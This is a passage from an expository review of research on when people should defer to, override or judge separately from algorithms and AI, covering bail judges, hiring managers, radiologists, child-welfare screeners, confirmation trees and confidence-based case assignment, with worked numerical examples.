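A user who can't tell when an AI is likely to be wrong may still know which partner is right more often. On this view, that is reason enough to defer to that partner in all or nearly all cases. Paul Meehl argued for this in 1954 about simple statistical formulas, and researchers have since tested the idea on judges, managers and doctors.

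### Meehl's argument

Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. An expert can weigh up the facts of each case, or a fixed formula can combine them. About 20 studies had compared the two by 1954, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts. A 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, put the count at 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the experts.

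These comparisons alone don't show that experts should defer, because a weaker partner can improve a stronger one by overriding it in the right cases, as people with photographs did in the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues. The case for deference also depends on the premise that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that when experts modify a formula's conclusions, their wrong changes usually outnumber their right ones. In that case, the team is less accurate than the formula alone. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restated the argument, starting from parole decisions in Pennsylvania.

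### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that overriding a formula is sometimes justified. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we hear that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody would stick with the formula, because the injury is decisive and easy to verify. The formula doesn't account for it because such accidents are too rare to appear in the data.

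Most facts that tempt people to make an exception are weaker evidence of an error than a broken leg. If an AI is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, it gives nine correct answers for every error. For an unusual fact to make an error more likely than a correct answer, it must be more than nine times as common among the AI's errors as among its correct answers. A broken leg easily passes that test, but a nervous manner in a job interview probably doesn't.

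A user who catches every real broken leg can still lose accuracy by seeing others that aren't there. For example, an AI might be right in 900 of 1,000 cases. In 20 of its 100 errors, the user knows a decisive fact and correctly overrides it. The user also overrides it in 5% of the other 980 cases, wrongly believing that they are exceptions. If the AI's error rate in these 49 cases is the same as in the rest of the 980, it is wrong in only about four of them. The user then makes 24 correct overrides and 45 incorrect ones, so the team gets 879 cases right instead of 900. To break even, the user would have to see false exceptions in no more than about 2.4% of the 980 cases.

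People also get little feedback on some of their overrides. A judge who detains someone against an algorithm's advice never finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released, so the judge can go on believing for years that such overrides are right.

Campagner and colleagues translate Meehl's ideas into probabilities. Their "Meehl's Postulate" holds when the AI is better than the person both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out. Their broken-leg condition is that the person is sometimes right when the AI misses a disease, and sometimes right when it raises a false alarm:

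Pr(x ∧ ¬a ∧ h) > 0 and Pr(¬x ∧ a ∧ ¬h) > 0

Here x means that the patient has the disease, a means that the AI reports it, and h means that the person reports it. Almost any two imperfect judges would meet this condition, because it counts lucky guesses as well as cases where the person knows something decisive. The condition makes correct overrides possible, but they could still be far rarer than incorrect ones.

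### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Bail decisions are a good test because judges often disagree with the algorithm and the law gives them a narrow aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A points-based algorithm recommended detaining the 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest and releasing the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

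The judges were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, which Angelova and colleagues define as missing court or being arrested again before the case ended. The misconduct rate was 14.8 percentage points higher among defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice than among those released in line with it. The paper's other figures imply rates of roughly 29% and 14%. So the algorithm did identify riskier people, but most of those released against its advice committed no misconduct. A recommendation to detain means that the risk is too high, which can be true even when misconduct is unlikely, so one can't simply judge the recommendation by whether the defendant later committed misconduct.

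A judge may also override the algorithm because they tolerate more risk, which isn't a prediction error. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

This requires outcomes for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained, and nobody observed those. The researchers got around the problem by using the court's shift system, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random within each shift. They then worked in three steps:

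1. For all defendants at or below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released.
2. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone in the group had gone free, as they would have under the algorithm at that cutoff.
3. They repeated this for other cutoffs and compared each judge with the estimate for the judge's own release rate.

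The extrapolation is short because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Without the near-random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. About 69% of all the judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although this figure is uncertain (standard error 14 percentage points). On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

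Angelova and colleagues add that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because the judges detained 17% of defendants, releasing everyone would also have raised the number who committed misconduct from about 13 to about 15 in every 100.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience made no significant difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but no other characteristic the researchers checked predicted who would be.

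The difference seems to come from private information, meaning facts that the judge had and the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, and estimated how each group would have done had it always followed the predictions. The two models did almost equally well. By departing from the predictions, the better judges did better than their model and the worse judges did worse than theirs.

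The case reports show that the worse judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as one about a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

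Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If such conditions prevent misconduct, these judges would have lower misconduct rates than the algorithm even without being better at choosing whom to release.

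The setting also gave judges few chances to discover a decisive fact that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing. Hearings lasted less than five minutes, and judges rarely questioned the defendant. Judges who learn more about each person might override more successfully.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring managers do meet the people they judge. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The main outcome was how long workers stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

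Hoffman and colleagues count an exception for each higher-rated applicant who goes unhired when a manager hires a lower-rated one, then divide the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose a manager has two jobs to fill and can choose from four green applicants and two lower-rated yellow ones. Hiring one of each makes three exceptions, because three green applicants go unhired. Hiring both yellows would make eight, the maximum, so the exception rate is 3/8, or 38%. The study's average rate of 22% is therefore not the share of hires who were exceptions, and it can't be compared directly with the judges' 18%.

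When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers they hired stayed in their jobs for about 6% less time than those hired by other managers at the same location. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful. But it is a correlation between managers, so we can't tell from it whether a manager who made few exceptions would have done better to make none.

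Because nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over but who started work in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, but this estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. The evidence against hiring reds was stronger, since passed-over yellows and greens stayed about 12% and 14% longer, respectively, than the reds hired before them. Applicants who were eventually hired may have been better than those who never were, which would make the managers' exceptions look worse than they were.

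The firms' records also omitted job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have made an exception. This probably doesn't explain the main result, which held in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs.

Hoffman and colleagues did not identify what distinguished the managers whose exceptions worked, but they point to features of the setting that may have made good exceptions rare. The managers seldom supervised the people they had hired, so they had few chances to correct mistaken beliefs. The jobs were also simple, and an interviewer's impressions may be more useful when the work is complex.

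### Radiologists with information the AI lacks

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that controlled what the decision-makers knew, which neither of those studies could do. In it, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw an AI's probability for each condition, and sometimes they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. Five experienced chest specialists had judged every case, and the researchers used their average opinion as the correct answer. This avoided the problem of missing outcomes, but the specialists could be wrong. The AI gave probabilities instead of recommendations, so there was no simple override rate.

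The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions changed their answers but didn't make them more accurate on average, whereas the clinical history did. The radiologists therefore had useful private information, and most had a more accurate partner, but they failed to combine their information with the AI's predictions.

Seeing the AI's predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a standard model of how people revise their beliefs, which in simplified form is:

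log of final odds = b × log of the AI's evidence + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

The AI's evidence is a ratio that measures how much more likely its output would be if the patient had the condition than if not. An ideal reasoner sets both b and d to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own evidence. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view, so b was smaller than d. They also wrongly treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

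Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a shadow on the scan and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1. The AI's evidence also favours disease by 4 to 1. If that evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But if the AI has only detected the same shadow, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight could never, by itself, make its predictions harmful, but counting the same evidence twice can.

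They recommend a partial form of deference. Depending on the AI's prediction, a case would go to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI, so better training could change the recommendation.

### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

The strongest field evidence for overriding AI advice comes from a case in which the AI had a fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which phone reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. To help them, a tool produced a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. When the score for removal was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

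The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so the tool had sometimes shown the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the tool should have shown. Workers followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

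The call workers' private information could account for this. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county records that the tool was supposed to use. If the tool treated a parent's long record as blank, a worker who looked could see that it wasn't. This comes close to a broken-leg case, because the worker knew a specific fact that the algorithm lacked.

Some of the pattern would have appeared even if workers had ignored the tool, because anyone who judges calls sensibly from the records will agree with correct scores more often than with wrong ones. But the workers' decisions changed markedly after the county introduced the tool, so they paid it some attention. A larger limitation is that De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the recalculated score as correct. This gave them a standard for every call, including those that nobody investigated, but it can't show whether workers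 could improve on a tool that was working properly.

People may notice errors in one direction more than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenders.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. They found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. This is a rough form of partial deference, and it is reasonable if mid-range scores carry little information about a family.

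Field studies of medical guidelines, which resemble simple algorithms, give mixed evidence on whether to defer. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which many doctors' departures from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat were no better than random. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medication less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more about their own cases.

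### Aims beyond the measured outcome

A decision that looks like a bad prediction may serve a purpose that the researchers didn't measure. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that risk is only one consideration in child welfare. Nobody expects workers to follow the risk score every time. A worker might close a high-scoring case because another investigation has just finished, and it would be wrong to count that override as an error.

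The bail and hiring researchers tried to rule this out. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally than the algorithm did, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so concern for racial fairness doesn't explain the others' poor results. Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output figures for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that managers accepted less loyal workers to get more productive ones.

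Some of the unmeasured aims are ones few people would defend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the personal consequences a judge faces for a decision, presumably because a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

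When the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, people can defer on the prediction and still choose the level of risk. A court could let each judge decide what share of defendants to release and use the algorithm to decide which ones. By Angelova and colleagues' estimates, this would have cut the misconduct rate by 2.4 points on average without detaining anyone extra. Dividing the decision this way wouldn't help with aims that the score leaves out, such as sparing a family a second investigation.

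### When the better partner is worse

An AI that is more accurate than its human partner on average can be less accurate for some groups. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%, but for one group, a tenth of all patients, the AI is right only 60% of the time while the doctor is still right 80% of the time. Following the doctor for that group and the AI for everyone else gives the right answer in 92% of cases, compared with 90% for always following the AI.

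A supporter of deference can accept this and apply the rule separately to each group, if there are enough past cases to show which partner is better in that group. Splitting the cases wouldn't always change the answer. In the bail study, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every subgroup that Angelova and colleagues examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

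Average accuracy can also hide a difference in the kinds of error. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill. An AI finds 25 of the ill patients and clears 940 of the healthy ones, so it is right 965 times. A doctor finds 45 and clears 855, so is right 900 times. Deferring to the more accurate AI would miss 20 more ill patients. This can't happen when Meehl's Postulate holds, because the AI is then better at both finding ill patients and clearing healthy ones. Checking whether the postulate holds is therefore more useful than checking accuracy alone.

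Which partner is more accurate also depends on the person. The AI in the radiology experiment outperformed 78% of the radiologists, so under this view the other 22% should have trusted their own judgment. An AI's record may also no longer apply after a fault like the one in Allegheny County. If every worker there had followed the score, the county could not have detected the fault from their decisions.

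### Overriding only above a level of confidence

If users always defer to the more accurate partner, the team cannot outperform that partner. In the bail study, full deference would have prevented the harm from most judges' overrides, but also lost the benefit from those of the best 10%. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to reliably identify the best ones and let only them override. Past performance offered some guidance, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

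Another compromise is to let everyone override, but only when they are confident enough. On a yes-or-no question where both errors are equally bad, overriding improves the result on average if the AI has a more than 50% chance of being wrong, given everything the user knows, including the AI's advice. The threshold changes if one error is worse. If missing a disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should override a verdict of "healthy" when the chance of disease is above 1 in 21, or about 5%, and override a verdict of "ill" only when the chance is below that.

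People's stated confidence is often too high, so the threshold for overriding the AI has to come from their record. In this invented log, a doctor overrode an AI 90 times and each time noted an estimate of how likely the AI was to be wrong. In this example, wrongly overriding the AI is as bad as wrongly accepting its advice.

| Stated chance that the AI is wrong | Correct overrides | Incorrect overrides | Net effect on right decisions |
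|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 14 | 26 | −12 |
| 70–89% | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| 90–100% | 15 | 5 | +10 |

In total, the doctor's overrides left the team with four fewer right decisions. If the doctor had overridden the AI only when at least 90% sure, the team would have gained ten. The doctor is overconfident even at that level, but is right 75% of the time, which is enough for the overrides to help. With only 20 cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 53% to 89%, so a hospital would want more data before relying on the rule. It would also have to keep checking the threshold, because one that works with one AI may be too low for a more accurate one.

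With such a threshold, the team can beat either partner alone if the overrides above it are right more often than not. The threshold protects a group for whom the AI performs worse only if users are more confident about cases in that group, and it doesn't address aims that the recorded outcome leaves out. It would also fail if users were as sure of their bad overrides as of their good ones. The worse judges' reaction to an unrelated violent crime suggests that a vivid event can sway people without giving them useful information.

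An organisation can limit overrides without asking about confidence. Hoffman and colleagues mention capping the number of exceptions, which should work if managers save them for the cases where they know the most. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to override high scores, and workers still overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. A stricter rule would accept only overrides that cite a specific fact missing from the AI's data, so that another person can check it.

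Angelova and colleagues also suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges used. Facts that keep recurring can become inputs, which leaves people to watch for those that are too rare or too new for the algorithm to learn from the data.

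## The view that person and AI should judge separately

A person who has seen the AI's answer can no longer give an independent opinion. On the third view of advice, a team is valuable because it provides an independent second opinion, so the person and the AI should judge separately and let a rule settle their disagreements. The person then has to solve the problem but never has to evaluate advice.

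Seeing an AI's advice before judging can make a person's agreement with the AI less informative. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person and an AI are each right in 80 of 100 cases and their errors are unrelated. If they judge separately, they agree in 68 cases and are both right in 64 of these, so a shared answer is correct 94% of the time. Now suppose the person sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. The person is still right in 80 cases, but the two now agree in 84 and are both right in 72 of these, or 86%. Shared answers are less reliable because the person now repeats 12 of the AI's 20 errors instead of four.

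*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, cites evidence that large groups' predictions can also become less varied, and their combination less accurate, when members see each other's predictions. An AI could have the same effect on forecasters who never speak to each other if many of them consult it. People also combine opinions poorly. According to research cited in *More Isn't Always Better*, they prefer to pick one opinion, rarely do better than a simple average, and often give their own estimate too much weight.

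Judging separately doesn't guarantee that a person's and an AI's errors will be unrelated, because both can misread the same blurred scan. Campagner and colleagues use unrelated errors only as an idealised baseline. Keeping the judgements separate just stops the AI's answer from adding to the errors the two would share anyway.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

One rule for settling disagreements is the hybrid confirmation tree, which Andersen and colleagues introduced in *Confirmation trees* (2023). It works as follows:

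1. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and that judgement is final.

On a yes-or-no question, this is a majority vote that stops as soon as two votes match. At least one person always supports the final answer, which matters where the law requires a human to be responsible for that answer.

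Suppose that each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the tree gives these results:

| First person | AI | Cases | What happens | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | Shared answer is final | 560 |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | Second person decides | 98 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | Second person decides | 168 |
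| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | Shared answer is final | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 826 |

If p is a person's accuracy and q is the AI's, the general formula adds up the three ways to reach a right answer:

accuracy of the tree = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

In the example, this is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%. The tree is more accurate than one person (70%) or the AI (80%) alone. It needs a second person in 380 of the 1,000 cases, so it uses 1.38 human judgements per case. A majority vote among three people, with the third voting only to break ties, would be right 78.4% of the time and use 2.42 judgements per case.

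By the formula, the tree beats a single person whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Beating the AI is harder. The tree overrules the AI only when both people contradict it, so they must be right more often than wrong in those cases. In the example, they are right 98 times and wrong 72 times. With people who are 70% accurate, the tree beats any AI that is less than about 84% accurate. With people who are 60% accurate, the limit falls to 69%.

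These limits assume that errors are unrelated. If the second person always gave the same answer as the first, the AI would have no influence, and the tree would be no better than one person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than individual people. In all six, the judges agreed with each other more than their accuracy alone would explain, which contradicts the assumption of unrelated errors.

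An organisation can adjust the tree to avoid the more harmful kind of error by changing how much evidence the AI needs to report a disease. If very weak evidence is enough, both people must usually say "healthy" to clear a patient. If the AI needs very strong evidence, both must usually say "ill" to diagnose one.

### The comparison with advice

*Beyond AI advice*, by some of the same researchers, compares the tree with giving people AI advice, using ten datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The researchers built the trees from recorded decisions. For each case, they applied the procedure to the AI's answer and the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged without advice, then averaged the results. They compared this average with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

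| Task | AI alone | Tree's lead over advised people (points) | 95% interval | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Criminal rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin lesions to biopsy | 83% | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Melanoma or mole | 80% | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
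| False news headlines | 52% | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The tree did better in all ten datasets, although four of the intervals include zero. Pooling the data gives an average lead of 4.45 points, but the simple average of the ten leads is 3.4. The pooled figure is higher because more than half of the cases come from the rearrest data, where the lead was unusually big. For a new task, 3.4 points is probably the better guess.

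The headlines result is weak evidence in any case. The AI, a language model, answered "unsure" for 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers scored those answers as wrong. In the simulated tree, "unsure" therefore counted as a vote for "false".

In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, the tree beat advice by 8 points when the first person was in the weakest third and by 1.9 points when that person was in the strongest. The second person's skill mattered more. With a strong second person, the tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, but with a weak one it did 1 to 3.3 points worse. *Beyond AI advice* therefore suggests saving senior staff for the disagreements.

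### What happens when the two disagree

In the ten datasets, the person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Advised people mostly kept their own answers, taking correct opposing advice 34% of the time and rejecting incorrect opposing advice 80% of the time. In the tree, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. For every 100 cases, these rates give the following numbers of right decisions:

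| Who settles the disagreement | Only the AI right (21 cases) | Only the first person right (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised person | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person in the tree | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always the AI | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The tree gains about eight right decisions by confirming correct AI answers and loses about four by confirming incorrect ones. But by these averages it does no better than always following the AI. So the results are much stronger evidence against the usual way of giving advice than for the claim that the tree beats both partners.

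The second person's 47% looks surprisingly low, since unaided people were right in roughly 69% of all cases. The likely reason is that the questions the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The first person happened to get these right, but a second person often didn't.

Over all cases where the AI was wrong, including those where the first person agreed with it, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. If these differences stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate overall than advised people with any AI that was right more than about 53% of the time, and the AIs in the data were right 77% of the time on average. A hospital that mainly wants people to catch the AI's errors might still prefer advice.

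### Poor discrimination or too little acceptance?

*Beyond AI advice* uses signal detection theory to explain why advised people fall short. Written with the hit rate (HR) and the false-alarm rate (FAR), their accuracy is:

accuracy with advice = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p)q × HR

This is the tree's formula with 1 − FAR replacing the second person's accuracy, p, in one place and HR replacing it in the other. So an advised person with no general leaning towards or against the AI matches the tree if they can tell good advice from bad as reliably as a second person could solve the problem. If people are 70% accurate, this requires a d' of about 1.05. For the book reviews, where people alone were 88% accurate, it requires about 2.35, which few users would reach.

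The paper concludes that people who receive advice don't distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough, and that they take too little advice. Its model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

The average rates suggest that the second weakness matters more. Advised people switched 34% of the time when the AI was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63, which indicates that they were reluctant to switch. The second person never saw any advice, but their answers can be scored in the same way. They matched the AI's answers 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d' of 0.48 and a c of −0.31. The second person's answers therefore matched the AI's much more often, but were barely better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If advised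 people had switched that readily, with no better judgement, they would have done almost as well as the tree without needing anyone else's time.

The fake hotel reviews are an extreme case because people alone did barely better than guessing, so asking a second person was like tossing a coin. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 70%. The tree still beat people who received ordinary advice by 6.7 points. But it did 6.0 points worse than people who had also been told how accurate the AI was, so telling them this seems to have helped more than using the tree.

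This exception appears in a second comparison, between the tree and advice with explanations or other information about the AI. It covers 16 experimental conditions, with 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. *Beyond AI advice* counts the tree as better in 11 conditions, about equal in two and worse in three. The three where it was worse all used the hotel reviews.

The score of 11 is less impressive than it looks. In three of those conditions, which also used the hotel reviews, participants saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's answer, so they had no advice to accept or reject. In seven of the other eight, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The tree's clearest win over explained advice was about 3 points, with dermatologists diagnosing melanoma.

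### Real tiebreakers

Nobody in the ten datasets broke a tie. The recorded answers came from people who thought they were judging an ordinary case, while a real second person would know the case was disputed. Knowing this might make the second person more careful, or more suspicious of the AI if they knew it was involved.

The comparison is also between one advised person and up to two people. The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so some of its advantage may come from the extra human judgement. A fairer test would give the advised group the same human time, for example by letting a second advised person review the disagreements. The tree adds work compared with one advised doctor, but it would save work in breast screening, where two radiologists often read every scan.

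Breast screening also provides the closest test with real tiebreakers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used past scans of 50,000 British women whose later health was known. The researchers replaced the second human reader with an AI, and 22 readers settled the 8,732 disputed cases in their usual way. Compared with two human readers, the study could rule out a loss of more than 5% in both the share of cancers found and the share of healthy women cleared. The tiebreakers corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer was found later, between screenings or at the next one. As in the simulated trees, a second person can overrule correct AI answers on cases that people find hard.

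According to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026), a human and an AI needed a third expert more often than two humans did, which reduced the saving. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) warns that simulations based on past data may underestimate this extra work.

Keeping the judgements separate to the end may also be difficult in practice. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), up to three human readers judged each woman's scans without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall her but the AI had flagged her scans, a panel of senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked, which made them advised users. Hiding the marks would have kept the panel's judgement independent, but the panel might then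 have missed the faint signs that the AI had detected.

### Weighting judgements by confidence

The tree gives every answer one vote, so a guess counts as much as a near-certain answer. A statistical model can instead use each judge's confidence, as in the photograph study by Steyvers and colleagues. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses logistic regression, which multiplies each judge's confidence by a weight learned from past cases and adds the results.

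Suppose an AI puts the chance that a patient is ill at 60%, and a doctor puts it at 5%. The tree would need a second doctor in this case, but the model can combine the two estimates. As log odds, they are 0.41 and −2.94. If past cases show that the doctor's confidence should get half as much weight as the AI's, the total is 0.41 − 1.47 = −1.06, or a 26% chance of illness. The result is below 50%, like the doctor's estimate, even though the model gives the AI more weight, because the AI's estimate was close to 50%.

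Combining separate judgments works if the person and the AI each tend to be more confident when they are right, and if they find different cases difficult. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* reports that the combination can beat either partner alone, even on tasks where the AI is better than the person. Larger groups can benefit too. In a 2025 study of medical diagnosis by Zöller and colleagues, groups of several people and several AI models did best, according to Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*.

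However, the model needs past cases with known answers, and probably new ones whenever the AI changes. The tree needs no such data, so it is easier to introduce for a new task, but it can't learn that one judge deserves more weight than another.

### Assigning each case to one partner

An organisation can also give each case to either the person or the AI instead of combining their answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. Taking the majority answer of several people raised the human score to 80.6%.

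The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it gave its most common verdict. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so using the human verdicts raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is modest for the human effort, since each sentence had more than five ratings on average. It may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

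Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its verdict. This evidence helped them when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing the verdict along with the AI's reasoning or confidence made raters less accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong. So it may be enough to hide the AI's verdict and let people use the evidence it has found. In a later round, however, after the raters had had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy.

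*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain from assigning cases by confidence. Its questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception by an AI. On 952 test questions, the human majority was right 49.9% of the time, GPT-5-mini 68.9%, and the best assignment rule 69.3%. The rule got about four more questions right than the AI alone, far too few to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, and no guide at all on the deception questions.

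Assignment therefore fails when an AI is confidently wrong, because no person looks at the case. The tree can catch such an error, because the first person may disagree with the AI however confident it is. But the tree needs a person to judge every case, while Jain and colleagues' rule needed people for only 15% of cases.

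## Can users learn to tell correct advice from incorrect advice?

Users who always defer to the stronger partner can't do better than that partner, and having the user and the AI judge separately requires extra people or a record of past cases. If users could learn to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, they would have much less need for either approach.

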